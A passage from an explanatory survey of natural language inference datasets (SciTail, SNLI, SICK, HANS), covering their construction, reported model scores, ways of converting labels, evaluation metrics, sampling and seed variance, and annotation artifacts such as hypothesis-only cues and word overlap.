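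Welbl and colleagues took the textbooks from online publishers such as CK-12 and OpenStax, which share their books freely, so a web search for a question might find the sentence that the worker had been reading. One SciQ question asks for the least dangerous radioactive decay, and its source paragraph states that "alpha decay is the least dangerous". If SciTail paired that sentence with the question's hypothesis, the premise would be little more than a paraphrase of the hypothesis.

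### Few hypotheses, many premises

Each SciTail hypothesis occurs in about 15 pairs on average. Yin and colleagues show four premises for the hypothesis that the Earth turns on its axis once a day. "Once per day, the earth rotates about its axis" entails it. "Pluto rotates once on its axis every 6.39 Earth days" does not, although it has many of the same words. One benefit of this repetition is that a model that always gives a hypothesis the same label must get some of these pairs wrong.

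It also means that SciTail's 23,596 training pairs contain only 1,542 different hypotheses, so the training set is less varied than its size suggests. SNLI has hundreds of thousands of different hypotheses. Across the whole SciTail dataset, the hypotheses use 4,010 distinct words and the premises use 23,968.

Repetition also makes the test scores less precise. The 2,126 test pairs come from 171 questions, about 12 pairs each, and a model that misinterprets a hypothesis may get several of the pairs that contain it wrong. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points if mistakes on different pairs are unrelated. At the other extreme, if the model gets all of a question's pairs right or all of them wrong, the margin is about 4.5 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so a difference of about a point between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

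### Scores at release

Khot and colleagues published these test scores in 2018. Parameters are a model's weights.

| Model | How it decides | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | Always answers "neutral" | None | 60.3% |
| N-gram overlap | Measures how many of the hypothesis's words and short word sequences are in the premise | 20 | 70.6% |
| ESIM | Reads both sentences in order and compares them word by word | 4.3 million | 70.6% |
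| Decomposable attention | Matches each word with similar words in the other sentence, ignoring order | 341,000 | 72.3% |
| DGEM, the team's own model | Checks phrases of the hypothesis and the relations between them | 112,000 | 77.3% |

ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI, but on SciTail it did no better than a 20-parameter model that only measures word overlap. A model that Yin and colleagues trained on premises alone reached 73.4% on SciTail, higher than ESIM or decomposable attention scored using both sentences.

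(The development set needs a separate baseline. Khot and colleagues give 63.3% as its majority score, but by their own counts the commonest label makes up 50.4%, the figure that Yin and colleagues and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) report.)

DGEM was an attempt to get beyond word matching. A program first breaks the hypothesis into phrases, such as "stems", "transport" and "a system of tubes", and records how they relate to each other. The model estimates how well the premise supports each phrase and each relation, then adds the two averages:

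score = average support for the phrases + average support for the relations

DGEM computes this score for both labels and picks the label with the higher score. Removing the relations lowered its accuracy considerably, to 70.8%. One neutral pair shows why the relations help. Its premise is "If the conditions are not cold enough, the precipitation will be rain", and its hypothesis is that precipitation commonly occurs along a cold front. Decomposable attention predicted "entailment" because the words are so similar. DGEM predicted "neutral" because it found nothing in the premise to connect precipitation with a front.

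DGEM still made similar mistakes. Khot and colleagues examined 20 of its errors on the development set, and in a fifth of them it had failed to detect that a key term was missing. For instance, it classified a sentence about water vapour being a gas in the atmosphere as support for the claim that water vapour is an *invisible* gas.

The team also tried training on SNLI, which has more than 20 times as many pairs, and reported no improvement on SciTail. They gave no figures, so this is only an early hint that what a model learns from captions may be of little use for science text. In a related experiment, Yin and colleagues trained their model once on SNLI and once on SciTail, then tested both versions on RTE-5, an older entailment dataset with two labels, where guessing gives 50%. The SNLI version scored 46.0% and the SciTail version 60.2%, despite its much smaller training set.

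### Later scores

The release scores probably understate what the models of early 2018 could do. That August, *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reported 86.0% for a model that converts each sentence into a separate vector before comparing the two. InferSent, an older model of the same type, reached 85.1% in the same experiments. Neither model used DGEM's analysis of the hypothesis, so some of the difficulty Khot and colleagues found must have come from the models they tried.

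Fine-tuned language models raised the scores much further. These are some of the best results on the official test set, mostly from the public leaderboard for Khot and colleagues' dataset:

| Date | Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | 88.3% |
| November 2018 | BigBird (Microsoft) | 93.8% |
| May 2019 | KD-MT-DNN (Microsoft) | 96.1% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 96.8% |
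| October 2020 | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | 97.7% |

DeBERTa's score was still the highest when the leaderboard closed to new entries in 2025. By then SciTail had become easier than SNLI for a fine-tuned model. According to *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), the version of ALUM that scored 96.8% on SciTail scored 93.4% on SNLI, whereas ESIM had scored 16 points lower on SciTail than on SNLI. Part of this reversal is probably due to SciTail's filter, which kept only pairs on which at least four of five workers agreed, while SNLI's test set includes many pairs on which its annotators disagreed.

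Newer and much larger models have not clearly improved on these results. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) gives 96.5% for Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, after fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA trains a small added update and leaves the original weights fixed. *Compress then Merge* (2026) gives the same figures to two decimal places for SciTail and five other datasets, so the two papers almost certainly used the same fine-tuned models and count as one result.

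Some published SciTail scores don't belong in this comparison. *DePT* (2023), which tests a less resource-intensive alternative to full fine-tuning, lists 652 validation pairs and 652 test pairs. Their total matches the size of the official development set, so the researchers probably split that set in half and left the official test set unused.

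## Making labels and scores comparable

SNLI and SICK have three labels and SciTail has two, so anyone who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another has to decide how to convert its labels. They also have to decide what counts as a contradiction, which measure to use, and how big a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful. It's best to make these choices before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to prefer whichever ones give the expected answer.

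### Answering a two-label question with three labels

A model fine-tuned on SNLI gives every pair three probabilities that add up to 1: *e* for entailment, *n* for neutral and *c* for contradiction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, tested such models on 14 other test sets and used two different rules for those without all three labels. Where the labels were "entailment" and "not entailment", they added the neutral and contradiction probabilities:

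P(not entailment) = *n* + *c*

For SciTail, they dropped the contradiction probability and rescaled the other two so that they add up to 1 again:

P(entailment) = *e* / (*e* + *n*)

The rules can produce opposite labels. Suppose a model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.25 to neutral and 0.35 to contradiction. Adding neutral and contradiction together gives 0.60 against entailment. If contradiction is dropped instead and the other two scores are rescaled to sum to 1, entailment wins with 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62.

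McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used another rule for HANS, a two-label test set they generated from templates to catch models that rely on word overlap and similar shortcuts. They took the most probable of the model's three labels, then counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

| Rule | Answers "entailment" when | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
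| Add neutral and contradiction | *e* > *n* + *c* | Not entailment |
| Take the top label, then merge | *e* > *n* and *e* > *c* | Entailment |
| Drop contradiction | *e* > *n* | Entailment |

Each condition in the table is easier to meet than the one above it, so dropping produces the most entailment answers and adding the fewest. McCoy and colleagues compared adding with the top-label rule and found little difference, because their models almost always assigned more than half the probability to a single label, in which case the two rules must agree. Dropping can still disagree with both. If a model assigns 0.05 to entailment, 0.01 to neutral and 0.94 to contradiction, dropping raises the probability of entailment to about 0.83.

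Adding seems the better rule for SciTail. Dropping would be correct if SciTail had no contradictions, because *e* / (*e* + *n*) is the probability of entailment once contradiction is ruled out. But SciTail's "neutral" is broader than SNLI's. Khot and colleagues had removed the "contradicts" option, so the few sentences that did contradict a hypothesis had no label of their own, and some may have ended up as neutral. A model trained on SNLI has also seen many contradictions in which the hypothesis simply describes a different activity, so it may well call an irrelevant web sentence a contradiction. Adding treats that answer as "not entailment", which is correct for SciTail, while dropping ignores it. A researcher who saves the three probabilities can easily report results under both rules.

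A model trained on SciTail can't answer "contradiction", so to test it on SNLI or SICK, researchers have to merge those datasets' "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailment". Bowman and colleagues did this to test older two-label systems. Always answering "not entailment" then scores 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, so 75% is a much less impressive score with two labels than with three. Researchers can also merge the labels before training, which gave McCoy and colleagues similar results on HANS to merging the model's answers afterward.

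### One event or two

Annotators of different datasets may have meant different things by the same three labels. This is partly why HANS has only two labels. If the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the two may have helped each other. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor didn't help the judge, which makes the pair look like a contradiction.

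"A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they describe two. Bowman and colleagues argue that a dataset has to adopt one reading throughout, and that each reading has a drawback. If annotators don't assume a single event, only broad general statements can contradict each other. If they always assume one, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the two sentences can't describe the same event.

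SNLI's instructions require the one-event reading, because workers wrote every hypothesis as another caption for the same photo. A worker who read that a dog was lying in the grass could assume it was the most prominent dog in the photo, and probably the only one. The workers who later checked the labels had similar instructions.

SICK's annotators had no such guidance. According to *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019), they weren't even told that the sentences came from pictures. Many of the sentences begin with "a", which in English usually introduces somebody new. Annotators therefore labeled the pair "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground" as neutral, since there could be two boys. They labeled "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" as neutral for the same reason.

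The annotators didn't follow the two-event reading consistently either. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva looked for pairs labelled a contradiction in only one direction. Such labels are inconsistent, because if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. They found 611 of these pairs, with the other direction labelled neutral in 603 and entailment in eight. That is about 6% of SICK, but the dataset has only 1,424 pairs labelled contradiction. Some of the 611 are plain mistakes or contain garbled sentences, but Kalouli and colleagues attribute 520 of them to the design of the dataset, mainly the missing guidance about whether the sentences share a subject.

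These labels are hard to correct. Reading every "a" as introducing a new person or thing would make nearly all the pairs neutral, except those with a blanket denial such as "There is no man chopping a log with an axe". Kalouli and colleagues instead assumed that both sentences describe the same event, but only where each makes one statement and the two are close in meaning. Under this rule, a sentence about a man getting off a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. "A man is eating a banana" and "The man is not eating a banana by a tree" don't contradict each other, because the tree makes it less likely that they describe the same man. Kalouli and colleagues admit that "close in meaning" is hard to define and may vary between annotators.

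The 2019 experiment shows how much explicit instructions can change labels. Twelve graduate students relabelled 224 SICK pairs in both directions, with three students judging each direction. The guidelines told them to imagine that the first sentence was a picture caption, and that two sentences about a man in red pants were about the same man. Their labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases. Some of these changes probably corrected ordinary errors, so the 17% does not measure the effect of the one-event rule alone.

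Even with the rule, the students agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. One student chose neutral for a girl getting a tattoo on her hand and a girl having one removed, because she might be doing both at once. Others applied the rule too widely and decided that two sumo wrestlers fighting contradicted a man riding a water toy. SNLI's workers similarly labelled "dog in pool" a contradiction of a caption about a young boy carrying a ball in a field of flowers. Kalouli, Real and colleagues later ran an experiment with pairs from both SNLI and SICK, and concluded that good guidelines make labelling easier but that some pairs are inherently harder than others.

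No rule for combining probabilities can fix a disagreement about what the labels mean, but merging neutral and contradiction removes much of it, because the pair of sentences about boats is "not entailment" on either reading. Scoring a model on SICK with three labels and again with two is therefore useful. Merging doesn't help when the reading determines whether there is an entailment. For example, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

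### Why accuracy is not enough

Marelli and colleagues scored the entailment part of their SemEval task by accuracy, and later researchers have mostly done the same. Accuracy is misleading when one label dominates. Of SICK's 4,906 test pairs, 2,790 are neutral, 1,404 are entailment and 712 are contradiction, so a program that always answers "neutral" gets 56.9% (the organisers reported 56.7% for this baseline).

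A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of correct label and answer, reveals what accuracy hides. Here is one for an imaginary model tested on SICK:

| Correct label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1,200 | 104 | 100 | 1,404 |
| Neutral | 490 | 950 | 1,350 | 2,790 |
| Contradiction | 22 | 50 | 640 | 712 |

The model gets 1,200 + 950 + 640 = 2,790 pairs right, the same number as always answering "neutral". It is obviously a better model, because it correctly labels most of the entailments and contradictions. Of its 2,116 errors, 1,350 are neutral pairs that it called contradictions. We would expect this error from a model that learned SNLI's one-event reading, but a model that labels pairs as contradictions too readily would also make it. Merging neutral and contradiction raises the imaginary model's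 accuracy to 85.4%, against 71.4% for always answering "not entailment".

Macro-F1 condenses some of this information into one number. For each label, precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

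Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels. Always answering "neutral" gives a precision of 0.569 and a recall of 1 for neutral, so the F1 for that label is 0.73. The F1 for each of the other two labels is 0, so the macro-F1 is 0.24. The imaginary model has an F1 of 0.77 for entailment, 0.49 for neutral and 0.46 for contradiction, so its macro-F1 is 0.57.

But on SICK, this measure gives the 712 contradictions as much weight as the 2,790 neutral pairs, even though the contradictions are the pairs whose labels are most in doubt. Accuracy is also needed for comparison with older work. It is therefore sensible to report both measures and publish the confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate any others.

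### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a model would have scored slightly differently on other pairs collected in the same way. For an accuracy *p* on *N* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way for a score of 57% on SICK's 4,906 test pairs, and about 1.9 points for a score of 72% on SciTail's 2,126. A SICK score of 58% is therefore not clear evidence that a model beats always answering "neutral", which scores about 57%.

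These margins are too small because the pairs aren't independent. SciTail's test pairs come from only 171 questions, so its margin at a score of 72% could be as wide as 6.7 points. SICK has the same problem to some extent, since up to 13 of its pairs can come from the same two descriptions.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than you would expect from their separate margins, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If one model is right on 150 SICK pairs that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 100 that the other gets right, it leads by 50 of the 4,906 pairs, or 1.0 point. The margin on that lead is about 1.96 × √(150 + 100) / 4,906, or 0.6 points, so the lead is probably real even though each score has a margin of 1.4 points.

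If a model hasn't trained on the target dataset, researchers can also test it on the whole dataset, including the pairs meant for training. Zhang and colleagues did this with SciTail, using 10,000 pairs for validation and the other 17,026 for testing. This reduces the sampling error but makes the scores harder to compare with those on the official test set. For example, always answering "neutral" gets 62.9% on their test pairs and 60.3% on the official ones.

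### Random seeds

Fine-tuning an encoder model repeatedly on the same data produces a different model for each random seed, the number that determines the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the training pairs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs.

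The models differed widely on HANS. In one group of pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The worst model got none of these right and the best got 66%. Someone who had trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes account of it, and in-dataset accuracy would not have revealed this variation.

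Swings this large are not typical of every target dataset. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on SNLI and MultiNLI combined, with ten seeds each. On SICK, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 points, depending on the model. On a set of pairs that require reasoning about numbers, it reached 5.25 points for the larger version of RoBERTa, which has the same structure as BERT but more training.

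To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if the model gets pair *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. Over many seeds,

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)

where the second sum runs over all combinations of two different pairs. The first part comes from individual answers changing independently, which largely cancels out over thousands of pairs. The second comes from answers that change together, and doesn't cancel out. These are the figures for the smaller version of BERT, in percentage points, with square roots taken to make them comparable with standard deviations:

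| Test set | Standard deviation between seeds | Independent part | Correlated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| SICK | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

The independent part of the instability is small on every dataset, and nearly all the instability on HANS comes from the correlated part. HANS has 1,000 pairs generated from each template, so when a model's prediction changes on one pair, it tends to change on hundreds. SICK also contains sentences rewritten by rule, though less mechanically, and it falls between SNLI and HANS.

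A standard deviation of 0.35 means that about 95% of runs fall within 0.7 points of the average, so the choice of seed affects overall accuracy on SICK less than sampling error does. This may not be true for a particular kind of pair, such as those in which a fish and a turtle swap roles, because accuracy on a small group can vary widely between seeds and barely change the overall score. Averaging over ten seeds cuts the seed error to about a third, but does not reduce the sampling error from the choice of test pairs.

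Picking the seed with the best validation score does not replace averaging over seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on paraphrase recognition. For the smaller BERT, the top 15% of seeds by validation score were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the models' true accuracy was only 0.21, so most of the differences between runs were due to chance in which pairs were in the test set. For the larger BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences between runs reflected differences in true accuracy.

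Researchers face a similar choice within a single run, because they usually save copies of the model at several points during training (checkpoints) and keep the best one. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on the source datasets poorly predicted which checkpoint would do best on other datasets. When they instead chose checkpoints by accuracy on part of SICK, BERT's average on the rest of SICK rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, and the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.55 to 1.26 points. This method uses labelled pairs from the target, so it isn't strictly direct transfer. Zhang and colleagues also used labelled pairs from their target datasets to decide when to stop training, which may make their transfer scores slightly higher than those of researchers who used only the source.

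## Scores a model can reach without inference

A transfer result must at least beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the target dataset's most common label. This is about 34% for SNLI's test set, 57% for SICK's and 60% for SciTail's. A model can do much better by using dataset-specific cues, without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call these cues annotation artifacts when they come from annotators' habits. A hypothesis-only baseline reveals cues in the second sentence, the hypothesis, because its input leaves out the premise. A word-overlap baseline shows how much a model can gain from counting shared words alone.

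### How writing to order marks the label

SNLI's workers wrote three sentences for each caption, and there is an easy way to write each one. For an entailed sentence, a worker can replace a detail with a more general word, such as "instrument" for "guitar". For a neutral sentence, the worker can add a purpose, a feeling or a family relationship. For a contradictory sentence, the worker can say that the person is asleep, which works with almost any caption because people post photos of activities.

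These solutions show up in the words. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in 133,629 of SNLI's training pairs. These are some that strongly predict one label:

| Label | Word in the hypothesis | Times it occurs | Share with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans | 128 | 95% |
| Entailment | activity | 47 | 83% |
| Neutral | tall | 418 | 85% |
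| Neutral | winning | 186 | 88% |
| Neutral | birthday | 227 | 83% |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1,747 | 84% |
| Contradiction | Nobody | 592 | 93% |
| Contradiction | cats | 199 | 89% |

Even the length of a hypothesis gives some information about its label. Khot and colleagues found that SNLI's entailed hypotheses average 3.6 words and its neutral ones 4.5, not counting very common words. We would expect this difference if workers wrote entailed sentences by dropping details and neutral ones by adding them. The difference is smaller in SICK (4.6 and 5.1) and in SciTail (6.7 and 7.0).

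To measure how strongly a word *w* is associated with a label *l*, researchers divide the number of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label by the number that contain the word at all:

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used this measure in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They found that "sleeping" occurs in 108 SNLI hypotheses and has a score of 0.88 for contradiction, which means about 95 of them are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, we would expect about 36. Proebsting and Poliak got 0.84 from a larger count, so the association is not an accident of a small sample.

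A single word is of little use, however, because most hypotheses don't contain it. "Sleeping" occurs in about 1.3% of the pairs that Proebsting and Poliak counted. A model that answers "contradiction" for those and guesses on the rest gains only 0.013 × (0.84 − 0.33), or about 0.7 percentage points. To do well, a model has to combine many weaker associations. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, does this by multiplying:

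score(*l*) = P(*l*) × P(*w*₁ | *l*) × P(*w*₂ | *l*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *l*)

Suppose a hypothesis has two informative words and, for each word, half of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, with the rest split equally between the other two labels. If the three labels are equally common, multiplying the probabilities for the two words gives 0.5² = 0.25 for contradiction and 0.25² = 0.0625 for each of the other labels. The probability of contradiction is then 0.25 / 0.375, or 67%, compared with 50% from either word alone.

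### Models that never see the premise

In 2018, several groups independently trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses alone. Tsuchiya's *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* used Naive Bayes and labelled 63.3% of the test pairs correctly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reached 67% with another simple text classifier in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a neural network that converts sentences into vectors, and reached 69.0%. Later scores also varied with the classifier. A simple recurrent network scored 64% in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019), and Proebsting and Poliak's fine-tuned BERT scored 72%.

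A hypothesis-only score is a minimum for the accuracy that can be reached from the hypotheses alone, since a better classifier may score higher. A weak baseline can make a full model look better than it is. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, trained a model that saw both sentences but averaged the word vectors in each, which discards word order. It scored 54.0% on SNLI, well below the models that saw only hypotheses. Someone who used it as the baseline might conclude that any model above 54% understands how words combine.

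Dasgupta and colleagues wrote test pairs that no model can reliably solve without using word order. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "the woman is less cheerful than the man" but entails "the man is less cheerful than the woman". The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order has to give them the same label and can get at most half of such pairs right.

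Poliak and colleagues trained their model separately on ten datasets. These are its results on four of them, with MultiNLI's taken from the development set:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0.0 |

The differences are largest for SNLI and MultiNLI, whose workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. MultiNLI's smaller difference suggests that more varied premises weaken the cues but do not remove them.

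SciTail's result is harder to explain. Nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label, and nearly all of them are true. Each test hypothesis is paired with about 12 premises, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can at best guess its more common label. None of the test hypotheses occur in the training data, so the model must have learned which kinds of statement tend to be supported by their premises. These may be simple facts that many web pages repeat. The 6.5-point lead over the majority baseline could partly be luck, since the test pairs come from only 171 questions. But the model also scored 66.6% on the development set, where the baseline is 50.4%, so some of the lead is probably real.

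SciTail's premises predict the label better than its hypotheses do. The model that Yin and colleagues trained on premises alone scored 73.4%, about seven points more than the hypothesis-only model. This may be because some web sentences, such as instructions for an experiment, rarely support any general statement. A hypothesis-only baseline for SciTail therefore misses much of what a model can get from one sentence.

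The BERT model that scored 90.4% on SNLI is 56 points above the majority baseline but only about 18 points above a BERT trained only on the hypotheses. For direct transfer, the fair comparison is instead with a hypothesis-only model trained on the same source dataset and tested on the same target. A model fine-tuned on SciTail has had no chance to learn that "sleeping" goes with contradiction in SNLI, so SNLI's own cues can't explain a score of, say, 60% on SNLI (with suitably merged labels).

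### Whether full models use the cues

A model that can reach 69% from cues in the hypothesis alone does not necessarily rely on them when it also has the premise. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge this limit of their method and cite Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who found that NLI models still use the premise in practice. A hypothesis-only baseline measures the cues in the data, and a different experiment is needed to find out how a full model uses them.

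One such experiment splits the test set by whether a classifier given only the hypothesis labels each pair correctly. Gururangan and colleagues called the pairs it got wrong "hard" and found that published models did much worse on them. Tsuchiya split the test set the same way with a Naive Bayes classifier and tested two LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence word by word. The parallel LSTM reads the two sentences separately, and the sequential one reads the premise first and keeps it in memory when it starts the hypothesis. Tsuchiya also tested both LSTMs with every premise word replaced by a symbol for an unknown word.

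| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs (6,219) | Hard pairs (3,605) | All pairs, premise words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel LSTM | 76.8% | 87.8% | 57.8% | 54.1% |
| Sequential LSTM | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% | 48.6% |

The easy pairs are defined as those the Naive Bayes cues label correctly and the hard pairs as those they label wrongly, so a model that followed only the cues would score 0% on the hard pairs. Both LSTMs scored above chance on them, so they must often have used the premise. But they did 25 to 30 points worse than on the easy pairs. Cues probably explain much of this gap, though perhaps not all, because some hard pairs may be difficult for people too. For instance, if a worker's "possible" sentence is so likely that it looks entailed, the cues and a careful reader may both give the wrong label.

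The test with hidden premises is harder to interpret. With no information about the scene, "neutral" is the sensible answer, and always giving it would score 32.8%. Both models scored well above this, so they had clearly learned to predict labels from hypotheses. However, their training included no premises made of unknown words, and the test gave them only the hypothesis to use. Their answers therefore don't show how much weight they give the hypothesis when the premise is readable. The sequential model scored higher than the parallel one with premises and lower without them, which suggests that it relied more on the premise.

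A real but irrelevant premise makes a fairer test. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premise of 279 pairs about mathematics with "Right adjoints preserve limits", a true statement unrelated to the hypotheses. Four large language models labelled essentially all the pairs neutral, which is correct. The models evidently didn't base their labels on the wording or truth of the hypotheses. But the result is weak evidence about models fine-tuned on SNLI, whose training data pairs "sleeping" and "nobody" with the label "contradiction" hundreds of times.

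Researchers still use hypothesis-only models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which tests a way to make full models less dependent on cues, includes one built on the encoder ELECTRA.

### Negation in SICK

SICK's hypotheses contain so little information about the labels that Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes model predicted "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. This is probably because SICK's makers reused sentences. In the turtle example, each rewritten sentence is paired with both of the simplified ones, and the label depends on which one it is paired with. A sentence about a turtle not hunting for fish contradicts one of them but may be neutral towards the other.

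Negative words are a strong cue in SICK, and Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) used them in *Illinois-LH* to catch most of the dataset's contradictions. They also tested a classifier whose only input was whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". It labelled pairs with a negation "contradiction" and all others "neutral". Although it never predicted "entailment", it scored 61.0% on SICK's 500 trial pairs, compared with 56.4% for always predicting "neutral".

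The results for each label show how reliable negation is as a cue for contradiction. The classifier found 86.4% of the contradictions, or 64 of 74 pairs. It labelled 85.4% of the 282 neutral pairs correctly and mistook the other 41 for contradictions. So of the 105 contradictory and neutral pairs with a negation, 64 are contradictions, or 61%. The share among all pairs with a negation is lower if some entailed pairs also contain one.

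Compared with always answering "neutral", the negation classifier gets 64 more SICK pairs right but 41 others wrong, a net gain of 4.6 points. If about half of the negations are in the second sentence, a hypothesis-only model, which sees only that sentence, could gain roughly 2.3 points. Tsuchiya found no gain, and neither did Poliak and colleagues, perhaps because SICK has only about 4,500 training pairs. The hypothesis-only result for SICK is therefore weaker evidence that cues are absent than the same result would be for SNLI.

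Dasgupta and colleagues found that negation predicts contradiction 58.4% of the time in SNLI, which is close to the figure for SICK. But only 3.3% of SNLI's contradictions contain a negation, compared with 86% of SICK's. If a model learns from SNLI that negation suggests contradiction, this will hardly affect its SNLI score but could let it identify most of SICK's contradictions. A high score on those contradictions is therefore poor evidence of inference.

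SICK's annotators also labeled explicit negation differently from other kinds of opposition. *NeuralLog* (2021) gives two pairs as an example. The annotators marked a man playing a guitar and a man not playing a guitar as a contradiction, but a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether the two sentences describe the same man. But a model trained on both pairs could learn to give the word "not" more weight than the conflict between the actions. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes that negative words also predict the label in FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims.

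### Word overlap

If a premise contains most of the hypothesis's words, it is more likely to entail the hypothesis. Khot and colleagues measured this as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, leaving out very common words. For example, "Two woman are holding packages" has four words that count: "two", "woman", "holding" and "packages". Its premise, about two women "holding to go packages", contains three of them, so the overlap is 0.75. ("Woman" and "women" don't match.) These are the averages for the training sets:

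| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| SNLI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| SciTail | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

SICK has the largest difference, probably because its makers often changed only a word or two to create an entailed sentence, while many neutral pairs combine separate descriptions. Lai and Hockenmaier trained a classifier on word overlap alone, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences. It scored 65.0% on the trial pairs, more than eight points above SICK's majority baseline, without identifying any contradictions. Adding a count of mutually exclusive phrases, such as "sit" and "stand" or "blue hat" and "no hat", raised the score to 71.0%, but the classifier still identified no contradictions.

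Khot and colleagues' 20-parameter word-overlap model beat the majority baseline on SciTail by ten points. Their conclusion, drawn from averages, that models can't easily gain from overlap therefore seems too optimistic. They found the premises by searching for the hypothesis's words, so neutral pairs share some words too, but the amount of overlap still differs clearly between the labels.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a harder problem for transfer experiments than words like "sleeping", because high overlap is a sign of entailment in all three datasets. A model that learns to rely on overlap in SNLI will still benefit from it on SICK or SciTail, so the size of the fall in accuracy after direct transfer can't show whether the model relies on it.

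Sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment can show whether a model relies on overlap. In HANS, a template-based test set, the premise contains all the hypothesis's words whether or not it entails the hypothesis, and models' poor results suggest that they rely on overlap. SICK includes some similar pairs, such as one in which a turtle and a fish swap roles, which has an overlap of 1. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the whole test set.

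### Cues in pairs written by language models

Language models can now write sentence pairs much more cheaply than crowd workers, so it matters whether their pairs contain fewer cues. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for the same captions, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 test pairs per model. They then fine-tuned BERT on each set of hypotheses without the premises. BERT scored 86% to 96% on test pairs from the same language model, compared with 72% on pairs written by SNLI's crowd workers.

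Wrong labels can't explain the difference. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. A dataset can evidently have accurate labels and still be easy to solve without reading the premises.

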